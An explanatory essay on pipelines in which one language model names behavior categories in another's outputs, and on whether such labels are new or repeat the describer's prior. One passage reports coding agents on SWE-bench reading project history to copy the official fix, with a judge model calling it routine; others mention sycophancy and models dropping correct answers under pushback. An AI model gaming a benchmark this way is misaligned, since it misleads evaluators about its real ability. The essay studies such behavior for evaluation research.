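# Do language models that describe AI behavior find new categories or repeat familiar ones?

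## How does a language model come to name a category of behavior?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots and coding agents run on such models and write far more than any research group can read. Since about 2022, researchers have used language models to do part of this reading. One model reads the outputs of another, software sorts the outputs into groups, and a model names what the outputs in each group have in common.

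The *target model* is the model under study, and the *describer* is the model that reads its outputs and names the behavior categories in them. A *behavior category* is a kind of behavior that many outputs share, such as apologizing before a refusal, and a *label* is the describer's name for a category. A researcher may learn something about the outputs from a label, or the label may be one the describer would have offered for almost any AI text. It is hard to tell which without knowing how the describer arrived at the label.

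### Why researchers want categories that nobody listed

Researchers usually study models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so they have to decide beforehand what to score. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, write that benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) "can only test for issues we think to look for". Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, add that many behavior tests record only a single word, "yes" or "no". Such a test can't distinguish two models that give the same answer but hedge or justify it differently.

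Scores also leave out a lot of detail. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Report Cards*, point to models with similar overall marks in mathematics, some of which did better on theoretical problems and others on applied ones. The raw transcripts would show the difference, but nobody can read thousands of them. A written list of behaviors is a compromise between scores and transcripts. Dunlap (2026), in *So What's the Vibe?*, argues that evaluation has become the bottleneck in building models, and that developers now need better ways to understand what their models do more than they need more capable models.

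In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) go further and blame a missing vocabulary. They argue that a strange gap between two benchmark scores can suggest that a model is doing something unknown, but someone still has to read the outputs to work out what it is. They define a behavior as a rule that predicts some feature of the output from the input, for instance whether the model will get stuck repeating itself. A good rule is short and reveals a lot about what the model will write.

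A case from software testing shows what a prepared list can miss. In the SWE-bench benchmark, an AI agent has to repair a known fault in a program. Some agents ran a command that prints the project's history, found the official repair there and copied it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model acting as judge, which called it "a routine investigation step". The judge recognized the problem only after the researchers gave it the report describing the exploit, although it had been shown the evidence the first time.

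### The common pipeline

Most systems go through much the same steps. Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models, is a convenient one to follow. (It mostly sorts what users ask for, but the machinery works the same way for what a model does.)

Researchers first collect a model's outputs. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million conversations, while other projects use a thousand. A behavior that is missing from the collection cannot appear in the results. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two description methods on a model trained to assume that its user was female. This was a *planted behavior*, meaning one that experimenters add to see whether a method finds it. Neither method found the assumption, and a later check showed that the model had never put it into words on the prompts used in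 the test.

Next the describer reads each output and writes short notes on it. Clio extracts "facets", such as the topic of the conversation or the task the user set. *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery*, a project on transcripts of Google's Gemini, asked for 10 to 20 notable features per piece of transcript. In Hodoscope, a tool for watching AI agents, the notes leave out task details so that two agents searching for a function in two different programs are grouped together. Some systems skip the notes and work directly from the text.

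A neural network then turns each note into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Hodoscope's standard setup uses 3,072 numbers for each summary. The distance between two lists serves as an estimate of how much the texts differ in meaning.

*Clustering* groups the embeddings that lie close together, without using predefined categories. Clio uses k-means, which starts with a chosen number of center points, assigns each text to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Other methods look for dense regions and may leave outlying texts ungrouped.

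Once a group has formed, a model reads a sample from it and writes a title. In Clio, the model also writes a short summary. The Gemini project gave the model 100 random features from each group and asked for a label of around five words.

A list of thousands of groups is still too long, so a further step merges them. Clio builds a hierarchy in which a narrow title about cancer immunology research might sit under a broad one about explaining scientific concepts. An analyst starts from a few dozen broad titles and works down to the narrower ones.

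The last step is *validation*, which checks the category against outputs that weren't used to propose it. If the describer saw one half of the data and wrote "apologizes before refusing", the other half should also contain apologies before refusals. A language model usually does this check because people are slow and expensive.

Developers also test whole pipelines on data with known contents. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic conversations from a fixed set of topics, and Clio sorted them into the correct top-level categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. They put the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81. The 94% accuracy is good evidence that the pipeline's steps work together and preserve ordinary topics. It is much weaker evidence that they would preserve strange behaviors, because the test used only categories that someone could write down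 in advance.

### Comparing two models

In the contrastive variant, the describer sees outputs from two models and states how they differ. This filters out many unremarkable observations, such as that both models answer a cooking question with a recipe. It also filters out any habit the two models share, however odd.

In Kempf and colleagues' version, two models answer the same prompts, and a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The pipeline embeds and clusters these differences. A language model then condenses each cluster into one hypothesis of the form "Model A does X more", where A is the model that does X more in most of the cluster's differences.

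They check each hypothesis on 500 fresh prompts. A judge model looks at both answers and returns 1 if the behavior is there and the hypothesis names the right model, −1 if it names the wrong one, and 0 if the behavior is in neither answer. Two numbers follow:

- *Frequency* is the share of prompts on which the verdict is not 0.
- *Accuracy* is the share of those prompts on which the verdict is 1.

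A hypothesis's accuracy and frequency can differ widely. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, meaning that it rarely applied but was always right when it did. The method also found that the newer of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables more often, a change Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed the increase, from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%.

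Pope and colleagues take more care over the prompts and the statistics. They group the prompts by meaning, so that the describer compares answers to similar prompts, and show it about 20 pairs of answers from one group. The describer then proposes one difference between the two models. A second model is given that difference and one new answer, without being told which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits one model or the other. The researchers keep the proposed difference if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of differences tested.

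Hodoscope also compares several groups of agents, but leaves people to interpret the differences. It plots the agents' actions on a map and highlights the regions where one group is overrepresented. A person clicks on the points there and decides what the behavior is and whether it is a problem.

### Starting from a model's internal activity

Some of the newer tools find their groups with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard recipe. The internal activity at one point in the model is a list of numbers, *h*. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list *z*, made up mostly of zeros, and rebuilds *h* from that. Training minimizes

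‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *D* is the rebuilding step. The first term penalizes a poor copy of *h* and the second penalizes activity in *z*, with λ setting the balance.

Each entry of *z* is a *latent*. One latent might become active on text about dogs, another on polite refusals. The autoencoder doesn't label its latents, so a language model does that here too. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to show a language model ten phrases that activate the latent and ten that do not, and ask what the first ten share. The paper's autoencoder has 65,536 latents and takes its input from a separate "reader" model, which can process text from any target model.

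### Where the method came from

The contrastive variant is older. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 five texts from each of two collections and had it complete a sentence about the difference. A second model re-ranked the proposals by testing them on 400 random pairs of texts. On 54 tasks that already had human-written descriptions, a mid-sized GPT-3 on its own came close to the human wording 7% of the time. Extra training and re-ranking raised that to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%.

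The same paper tests an early version of this question. The extra training used 302 hand-curated descriptions, and the model might simply have been repeating them. So the researchers also ran a system that could propose only those descriptions. By their ratings, it came close on 10 of the 54 tasks, while the mid-sized trained model came close on 33. Repeating the list therefore explains little of the result. The control doesn't rule out that the model was repeating descriptions from the far larger stock GPT-3 had picked up before the extra training.

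A year later, in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let the user state a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They collected 675 open problems, some of which compared the outputs of two language models, and set aside half of each collection for validation. Stating the goal made the system propose relevant differences 31% more often. That is useful to a doctor with a question, but it also shows how much the wording of a request can affect what a describer reports.

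In 2024 the target models became the main subject. For Report Cards, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarize how one model handles a topic, such as high-school physics. When the describer read everything in one pass, its summaries were too general, so they had it read a few answers at a time and merge its drafts. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, compared pairs of models along axes such as formal to friendly. Their describer, GPT-4o, read pairs of answers in batches of five and was instructed to propose axes that people can easily interpret. In 80% of cases, the resulting axes were enough to tell which of two models had written an answer.

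VibeCheck also compared GPT-4o's observations with those of 200 people, whom an earlier project had asked how ChatGPT's answers differed from human writers'. GPT-4o recovered most of their observations but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it keeps strictly to the question where people wander off it. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the misses to a weakness in GPT-4o as a describer, since both observations concern faults of GPT models themselves.

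Tools from 2025 and 2026 mostly recombine these parts. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) look for the kinds of words in context that one model predicts better than another. A sparse autoencoder groups the words, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels each group. In a second round, Claude may keep the label, replace it or discard the group. StringSight, an open-source package, runs the common pipeline on any transcripts a user uploads.

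### An invented example

A hypothetical target model turns the seventh item of every list it writes into a question. When a user asks for ten ways to cut a heating bill, the model gives six plain instructions, then "Have you checked the seals around your windows?", then three more instructions. A describer reads a few hundred of the model's answers and returns the label "engaging tone".

The label isn't wrong, because the answers do contain questions addressed to the reader, and many people would call that engaging. It would probably pass validation too. If a judge is given new pairs of answers, one from this model and one from an ordinary model, the judge has a fair reason to pick the right one wherever a list reaches seven items. Accuracy could be high, and frequency would roughly follow the share of long lists.

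The label "engaging tone" omits nearly everything a researcher would want to know, including the position of the question, the condition that triggers it, and the fact that it happens every time. By the standard of Holtzman and colleagues, the label is a poor rule because it predicts so little. Someone who had only the label would expect warmth in the model's emails and poems, where there is nothing unusual, and would not predict that the next seventh item will be a question. An engineer would likely dismiss a report of "engaging tone" but would look for a fault in the training data if told that "the seventh item is always a question."

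The describer learned its words for AI behavior from what people had already written about AI. They had written a great deal about toxicity, verbosity, flattery and tone, and presumably nothing about seventh items. StringSight's documentation gives "Reasoning Transparency" and "Communication Style" as sample cluster names, and either would suit almost any chatbot. The *describer's prior* is how likely a describer is to offer each category before it has seen any outputs. If the field has as few words for behavior as Holtzman and colleagues think, a model that learned from the field's writing will lack the same words. When it sees a behavior that has no name, it may report the most similar behavior that has one.

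## In what senses can a described category be new?

Suppose a describer did report that "the seventh item of every list is a question". Most readers would call that a new category, although every word in it is old and so is every idea. "New" can mean at least four things here:

- The label is a *new word*.
- The category is a *new concept*, which no short familiar label captures.
- The category is *new to the researchers*. They know the concept, but nobody expected to find it in these outputs.
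- The category is *new to the describer*, which would not have offered it without seeing the outputs.

### New words and new concepts

A new word is easy to make and need not name anything new. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added invented words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small Google model, and trained only the numbers that represent each word. One of these words named a familiar concept, brevity. It was trained on examples of single-sentence answers, and it cut Gemma's answers from an average of 43 sentences to about two.

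The same experiment produced a borderline case. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the invented word, its suggestions included "lack". They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", and the average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. The word "lack" and the concept of brevity are both old, but no English speaker uses "lack" to mean "brief". If a describer wrote that a model "gives lack answers", a human reader would probably misunderstand it.

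The clearest case of a new concept comes from chess. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that machines have concepts that people lack, citing work on AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. Researchers extracted concepts that human players did not have from AlphaZero, then taught them to four top grandmasters.

A familiar label can also refer to a new concept. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call what the unit tracks "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

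Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely concede that a longer description in existing words can always do the job of a new term, but they argue that long descriptions are clumsy to reuse and to combine with other ideas. The seventh-item habit is a borderline case because no stock label covers it, but one sentence describes it completely. The philosopher Margaret Boden, quoted in *Creativity identified with transformation*, has a stricter test, under which an idea is merely novel if the rules that generate familiar ideas could also have generated it. The seventh-item habit is merely novel by this test, but the test is too strict to be of much use to an engineer looking for a fault in a model.

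### New to the researchers

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a familiar concept in an unexpected place. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which nobody had planned. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors that mentioned creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

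A claim that nobody expected a finding needs a date and a list of people. A safety researcher had already noticed a few uses of "goblin" and asked colleagues to include the word in a check on verbal tics, so at least one person partly expected the result of the count. Boden's *Creativity in a nutshell* similarly distinguishes an idea that is new to the person who has it from one that is new in history. A girl who had never read *Macbeth* could still invent the comparison of sleep to mending a sleeve, and it would be new to her even though Shakespeare had it first.

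Some cases are borderline because a finding can seem predictable in hindsight. Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, another company's model. As expected, the retrained version reasoned step by step. It also rejected harmful ideas more consistently, a change they call less obvious. They note that it makes sense in hindsight, because DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained heavily on human feedback. A colleague who knew that history might have predicted the change, but it's hard to tell without predictions written down beforehand.

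*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a position paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), gives a definition that avoids some of this trouble. A concept is "unknown" if the researcher "cannot specify the particular concept that answers their question", even if the researcher would understand it once someone revealed it. In the paper's example, a researcher knows what surprise is but doesn't know that surprise in a headline predicts how many people click on it.

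The definition covers the goblins. It also covers new concepts, since nobody can specify in advance a concept they don't have. It applies whether or not the label is a new word. It doesn't depend on the describer's expectations, so a category can count as unknown even if the describer would have proposed it without seeing the data. Nor does the category have to be surprising. For example, an editor might list a dozen guesses about what makes people click, including surprise, and still be unable to specify which of them the data would support.

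### New to the describer

Whether a category is new to the describer depends on what the describer would have written anyway. Let *T* be the task, meaning all the instructions the describer receives, and *D* the outputs it reads. The describer's prior can then be written as a probability distribution over categories given only the task:

*P*(*c* | *T*)

This is the probability that a category picked at random from the describer's answers is *c* when the describer has seen no outputs. Once it has read the outputs *D*, the distribution becomes *P*(*c* | *T*, *D*). *Data dependence* is how much that distribution changes when researchers replace or withhold the outputs. If the distribution stays the same whatever *D* contains, reading the outputs has no effect on which categories the describer gives.

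Researchers can sample from a model's prior by deleting the data from the prompt. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) does this with a task in which a language model proposes rules that a set of numbers might follow. The control prompt keeps the sample rules, such as "The number is even", but omits the numbers, and the model continues the list. A single list shows only part of the prior, because the model might have listed a missing category next. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a more thorough method, in which each prediction GPT-4 makes becomes the data for its next one, and the process is repeated in 100 separate chains. If the model updates its beliefs roughly as probability theory prescribes, the distribution of its predictions should eventually match its prior.

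The prior depends on both the describer and the task. *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* asked its describer for "novel or surprising behaviors", but also gave it more than twenty sample features, including "Uses emojis", "Sycophantic response" and "Hallucinates tool call", and asked it not to anchor on them. If the describer then reports an invented tool call, whether that category is new is a borderline case. The describer might never have offered it without the examples, but this prompt practically suggested it.

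The clearest case of a category new to the describer comes from Pope and colleagues. They edited ten facts directly into a small Llama model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards the model kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the USSR when the prompt was about something else, and it described entertainers as political figures. A yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change. A describer would be unlikely to suggest "talks about Albania" as a category before reading the outputs.

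### The describer's expectations and the researchers'

The Albania finding surprised the researchers too, but a description of AI behavior can be improbable under a language model's prior and still be what experts expect, or the reverse. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) deliberately uses a model's prior to approximate what experts would expect a correlation to be, so that they can concentrate on the correlations worth investigating. That may be a sensible shortcut for sorting through thousands of correlations, but it is less safe for descriptions of AI behavior because the two kinds of expectation can differ.

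A description can use a familiar category and still surprise the researchers. Kempf and colleagues looked at the model trained on risky financial advice and found that its answers had also become drastically shorter. Length is one of the most obvious things to say about AI text, but nobody had trained the model to be brief. With planted behaviors, the researchers already know what the describer should find, but the describer can't easily guess it. Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and did not tell the describer which. A describer guessing blind would usually have named the wrong persona, but in every run at least one of the describer's validated descriptions matched the assigned one.

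Other findings surprise neither side. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had models read ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and diagnose what had gone wrong. Besides individual failures, the models reported that GPT-5 had a less colloquial tone than GPT-4o, which users had been saying on social media for some time.

| | Researchers expected it | Researchers did not expect it |
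|---|---|---|
| **Describer would probably offer it without outputs** | GPT-5's less colloquial tone | Shorter answers after training on financial advice |
| **Describer would probably not offer it without outputs** | A planted persona | Albania and the USSR after ten factual edits |

The rows are based on judgment, since none of these four examples comes with a measurement of the describer's prior. None of them involves a new word or concept.

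### An expected category can be true

Some of the top row is worth keeping. Kempf and colleagues found that the retrained model's answers averaged 68.1 words and word fragments, compared with 495.8 for the original. The describer correctly said that the answers differed in length and which model's were shorter, and a guess would have picked the right model only half the time. A describer that expects a familiar category may still have examined the answers before reporting it.

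Sheahan's result is harder to interpret. The judges worked from the text of the conversations, and Sheahan treats the match with public opinion as a check that they detect real differences. But a judge whose training data included the complaints about GPT-5 might have called it "less warm" whatever the conversations contained. A finding that is both true and expected could come from the conversations or from the training data. Changing the conversations and checking whether the finding changes would help distinguish the two.

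An older dispute about image classifiers shows that even that test can mislead. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changed, the paper argued, the method wasn't explaining what the network had learned. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that when an image contains only a single handwritten digit, highlighting the digit may be correct for both networks. They built images for which the correct maps would differ, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and trained a network to label only the espresso. A mapping method that had failed the original test now gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks.

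Descriptions of AI behavior have the same problem, because AI models resemble each other. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behavior on nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with their behavior (1 would be perfect and 0 no relation). When they were asked instead about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. So the predictions contained some truth, but about AI agents in general.

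They also estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation in test results was specific to one model. On capability tests, the share was only about 4%, since the models mostly did worst on the same subjects. On tests of whether an agent keeps to a policy, it was as high as 97%. A description that stays the same when the model changes is therefore unremarkable on the capability tests, but it should make a researcher suspicious on the policy tests.

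### An unexpected category can be noise

An unusual label is no more reliable than a familiar one. Pope and colleagues also compared a Llama model with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The describer was instructed to name a difference, so it proposed one for each of the 135 groups of personality prompts. None passed validation.

A describer can always find a label in some accident of the 20 pairs of answers it sees. For example, if three of one model's answers happen to mention rivers, the label "mentions rivers" would be new to both the describer and the researchers. It would also show high data dependence, since another sample would contain other accidents. Data dependence can therefore show that a describer reacts to what it reads, but not that its description is right.

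Unexpected categories also warrant stricter checks for a statistical reason. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* explains that the chance of a positive result being true depends on how likely the claim was before the test. For example, a validation test might pass 80% of true categories and 5% of false ones. If 500 of 1,000 plausible proposals are true, 400 true ones and 25 false ones pass, so 94% of those that pass are true. If only 40 of 1,000 far-fetched proposals are true, 32 true ones and 48 false ones pass, so only 40% of those that pass are true.

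The correction that Pope and colleagues apply limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5% across the whole list, but the false ones may be mostly among the odd labels. Weak evidence of such a pattern comes from the behavioral sciences, where *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* reports that more surprising findings replicated less often, although its statistical support for this was inconclusive.

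The arithmetic deals with the probability that a category is true, which is separate from the describer's prior probability of mentioning it. A describer could be very unlikely to mention a behavior that nobody has named, even if that behavior is very common in the outputs.

### An example with invented numbers

A describer reads 300 answers from model A and reports ten categories. The researchers then ask it for a list without showing it any answers, which gives the no-data baseline, and eight of the ten are on that list. Finally they swap in 300 answers from model B. Seven of the eight come back:

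- long answers, bulleted lists, hedging, politeness, disclaimers, offers of further help and restating the question are on the no-data list, and the describer reports them for both models;
- flattery is on the no-data list, but the describer reports it only for A;
- questions inside lists and mentions of the weather are not on the no-data list, and the describer reports them only for A.

The researchers can conclude that those seven labels, as worded, do not distinguish A from B. A developer who wants to know what is peculiar to A can set them aside, unless the two models differ in how often they show the behaviors described. This does not mean that the describer invented 80% of its report, or 70% of it, since both models may well write long, polite answers full of bullet points.

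To test whether the describer's report is based on A's answers, the researchers need to change the answers in a way that should change the report. They could rewrite every bulleted list as ordinary prose. If the report still mentions "bulleted lists", the describer didn't get that from the text.

Flattery looks like an expected category that the describer did read from the data. But describers rarely give the same list twice, so before drawing that conclusion, the researchers should run the describer again on A's original answers. If two or three categories out of ten usually change between runs on identical text, losing three after the swap is very weak evidence that the describer read them from the data.

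The questions and the weather remain. Their absence from the no-data list is weaker evidence than it seems, because either could have been the eleventh item. The researchers collect fresh answers from both models and count how often each feature appears. A mentions the weather no more often than B does, but nearly all of A's longer lists contain a question, while B's almost never do. The describer has therefore made one discovery, the questions, though its label omits the fact that the question is always the seventh item.

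## Can a describer name a behavior for which it has no word?

A describer that reports "questions inside lists" and leaves out the seventh position may have overlooked the position or lacked a convenient way to express it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think missing words are a general obstacle to understanding AI. Their argument is about people who study machines, but it should also apply to describers, which learned their vocabulary from people and write for them.

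### The argument for new words

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and machines have different concepts.
2. Existing words stand for people's concepts.
3. To understand or control a machine, people must be able to refer to its concepts, and briefly enough to use the reference again.
4. So understanding AI requires new words.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume that people and machines have different concepts, and they offer an example but no proof. Their example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked very strange compared with the usual play of top professionals. They suggest that AlphaGo was applying a general pattern that people have yet to identify. They also doubt that larger models will converge on human concepts, since a machine that surpasses people will presumably have more concepts that people lack.

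The claim about existing words is shakier, because the same word can affect a person and a model differently. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, calculated which adjectives have similar effects on a model's writing and compared the results with what human annotators expected. When they asked Llama 3 8B for "enthusiastic" text, it wrote more dishonest text than usual 97% of the time. When the model edited text to be "humorous", the text always became more demeaning. So a familiar word can hide an unfamiliar concept, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim fear, but the researchers could still report the mismatch by pairing two existing words.

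Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely accept that a long description could replace a new word, so their argument for new words rests mainly on brevity. Their example is "house", without which people could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Brevity is a good reason to want new words, but it doesn't show that AI can't be understood without them. Hewitt et al. also grant that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

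### How researchers train a new word

A language model stores an embedding for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a word in four steps:

1. They add an entry to the vocabulary and give it the embedding of an existing word, in their case "ensure".
2. They write prompts that use the new word in an otherwise ordinary sentence.
3. They pair each prompt with a preferred answer, which shows the concept, and a rejected answer, which doesn't.
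4. They adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, until the model favors the preferred answers.

In symbols, they look for the embedding *E*<sub>w</sub> that minimizes the average of

*L*(*x*, *y*<sub>c</sub>, *y*<sub>r</sub>)

where *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>c</sub> the preferred answer, *y*<sub>r</sub> the rejected one, and *L* a penalty that falls as the model comes to favor *y*<sub>c</sub>. Since the rest of the model stays frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

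They tried this on a small Gemma model that never complied on the test prompts when asked for 600 to 1,000 words. They then trained a new word to replace "ensure" in the sentence "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words", using answers of the right length from a larger model as the preferred examples. With the new word, many more answers fell within the range.

Another new word stood for diversity. When asked to pick a whole number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always picked 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

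English already has words for length and diversity, so these experiments show only that a model can learn a word from examples. A third experiment comes closer to naming something English has no word for. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers from 1 to 5 and trained a word for whatever it scored highly. Answers averaged 3.8 when the request was for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it was for "extremely not" good ones. To find out what the word meant, the researchers still had to read some answers and describe them in existing words. They described a good answer as effusive and rich in language, and noted that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores.

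### Asking the model what its new word means

In their follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had the model translate the words itself. They trained words for seven simple behaviors in a newer Gemma model, using 2,100 examples for each, and asked the model twelve questions about each word, such as what kind of responses it describes. Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the replies into one instruction.

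A model might make up such an explanation, so they tested each one by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word. They measured how far this moved Gemma from its normal behavior toward the training examples:

share of gap closed = (score with the explanation − normal score) / (training examples' score − normal score)

A result of 0% means no effect, and 100% means the behavior was as strong as in the training examples. They also asked Gemma for one-word synonyms and tested those the same way.

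| Behavior | Trained word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions did nearly as well as the made-up words. This is encouraging for describers because Gemma had learned each behavior under a meaningless name, yet its replies contained enough information for a usable description in English. Wrong answers, for example, were described as "like a digital shrug".

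But most of the questions also asked Gemma to give an example of the kind of answer it was describing, so its replies could display the behavior as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like". Gemma may have used the word often in its replies, and Gemini may have detected this. If so, Gemini was acting as an ordinary describer that reads outputs. It didn't do this very well, since it also asked for a "solitary, introspective" tone, which wasn't in the training instruction, and its description closed only 32% of the gap.

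The single-word synonyms are stranger, and Hewitt and colleagues call them *machine-only synonyms*. "Lack" shortens answers in both Gemma and Gemini. It came from a reply in which Gemma wrongly explained the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Asking for an "identical" answer cut Gemma's average answer from 787 words to 381, and asking for a "tiny" answer moved Gemma 24% of the way toward wrong answers. Hewitt and colleagues also include "unrivaled", which produces some flattery, though most people could probably guess that connection.

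Some of the odd synonyms probably describe what the new word's embedding originally meant. The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which had almost no effect.

Later work suggests that new words are less necessary for steering a model than they first appeared. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B. Their new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and a plain English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction closed 85.7% and the new word 69.2%. When they asked Mistral about the word for child-friendly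 answers, it occasionally coined other words, including "Poornessily" and "Mutexpoitary". They suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the trained word.

A word that steers a model doesn't automatically work as a name, which is what a describer needs. In a pilot on two small Qwen models, Africa and Holmes (2026, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*) trained words only through requests of the form "Give me a … answer", and the words failed as names in 11 of 12 tests. Africa and Holmes got better results by training the word on questions about sample answers: whether an answer contains the behavior, which of two answers contains more of it, and what the behavior is called.

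With that training, three larger models scored 93% to 100% on recognizing and comparing every behavior except harassment. They were less accurate at producing the word themselves. Gemma's naming accuracy was only 44% to 65% for dangerous advice about sports or finance. When Africa and Holmes asked what the word for dangerous sports advice meant, Qwen most often answered "imbalance", and occasionally "risky" or "careless". Gemma most often answered "understand". OLMo answered "entity" and "object", roughly as expected for a word that had started as a copy of "thing".

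So a model can apply a category reliably without being able to explain it. A describer like that could count how often a behavior occurs but couldn't tell a reader what the behavior is. The training also required about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the behavior and one without, so somebody had to find the behavior before the model could have a word for it.

### Long descriptions in ordinary words

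The main reply to the argument is that ordinary words can be combined without limit. One sentence is enough to describe the seventh-item habit: "In lists of seven or more items, the seventh is a question to the reader and the others are plain instructions." Even the five-word version "Seventh list item is question" conveys the main point. If a describer reports "engaging tone" instead, a lack of vocabulary isn't the reason. Either it didn't detect the item's position, or it did and used a more familiar phrase anyway.

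Five words are too few when the habit has conditions. Suppose the question appears only in lists of instructions, and only when the user's message contains no capital letters. These conditions fit in one sentence, but not in a title of a few words. If the describer keeps "asks questions" and drops the conditions, an engineer who tries to reproduce the habit will mostly fail. Many pipelines still use short titles. The table above shows roughly how much is lost, with 83% for long descriptions and 39% for the best single words, though titles usually have several words and probably lose less.

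A reader must also be able to tell what a long description refers to. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested this with tangrams, which are figures made of simple geometric shapes and have no established names. One player described a figure and the other had to pick it out from a set of ten. The players swapped roles each turn, and every figure came up five times.

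- Pairs of people began with about 20 words per description and ended with 6, often a comparison such as "the ice skater". Their accuracy rose from 81% to 93%.
- Pairs of GPT-5 copies began with 58 words and ended with 56, mostly about shapes and positions. Their accuracy rose from 56% to 99%.
- Mixed pairs ended with about 30 words and only 70% accuracy.

The GPT-5 pairs strongly support the reply, because they identified nameless things almost perfectly by describing them at length in ordinary words. The mixed pairs show its limits. When the researchers told GPT-5 in a second experiment to be brief and use comparisons, messages in mixed pairs became as short as those between people, but the pairs were still much less accurate. A description could therefore pass validation by a judge model and still mislead the person who reads the report. Short labels carry a further risk. "The ice skater"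 worked because the people using it had already discussed the figure and received feedback on their choices, and someone reading a list of categories has no such history with the describer.

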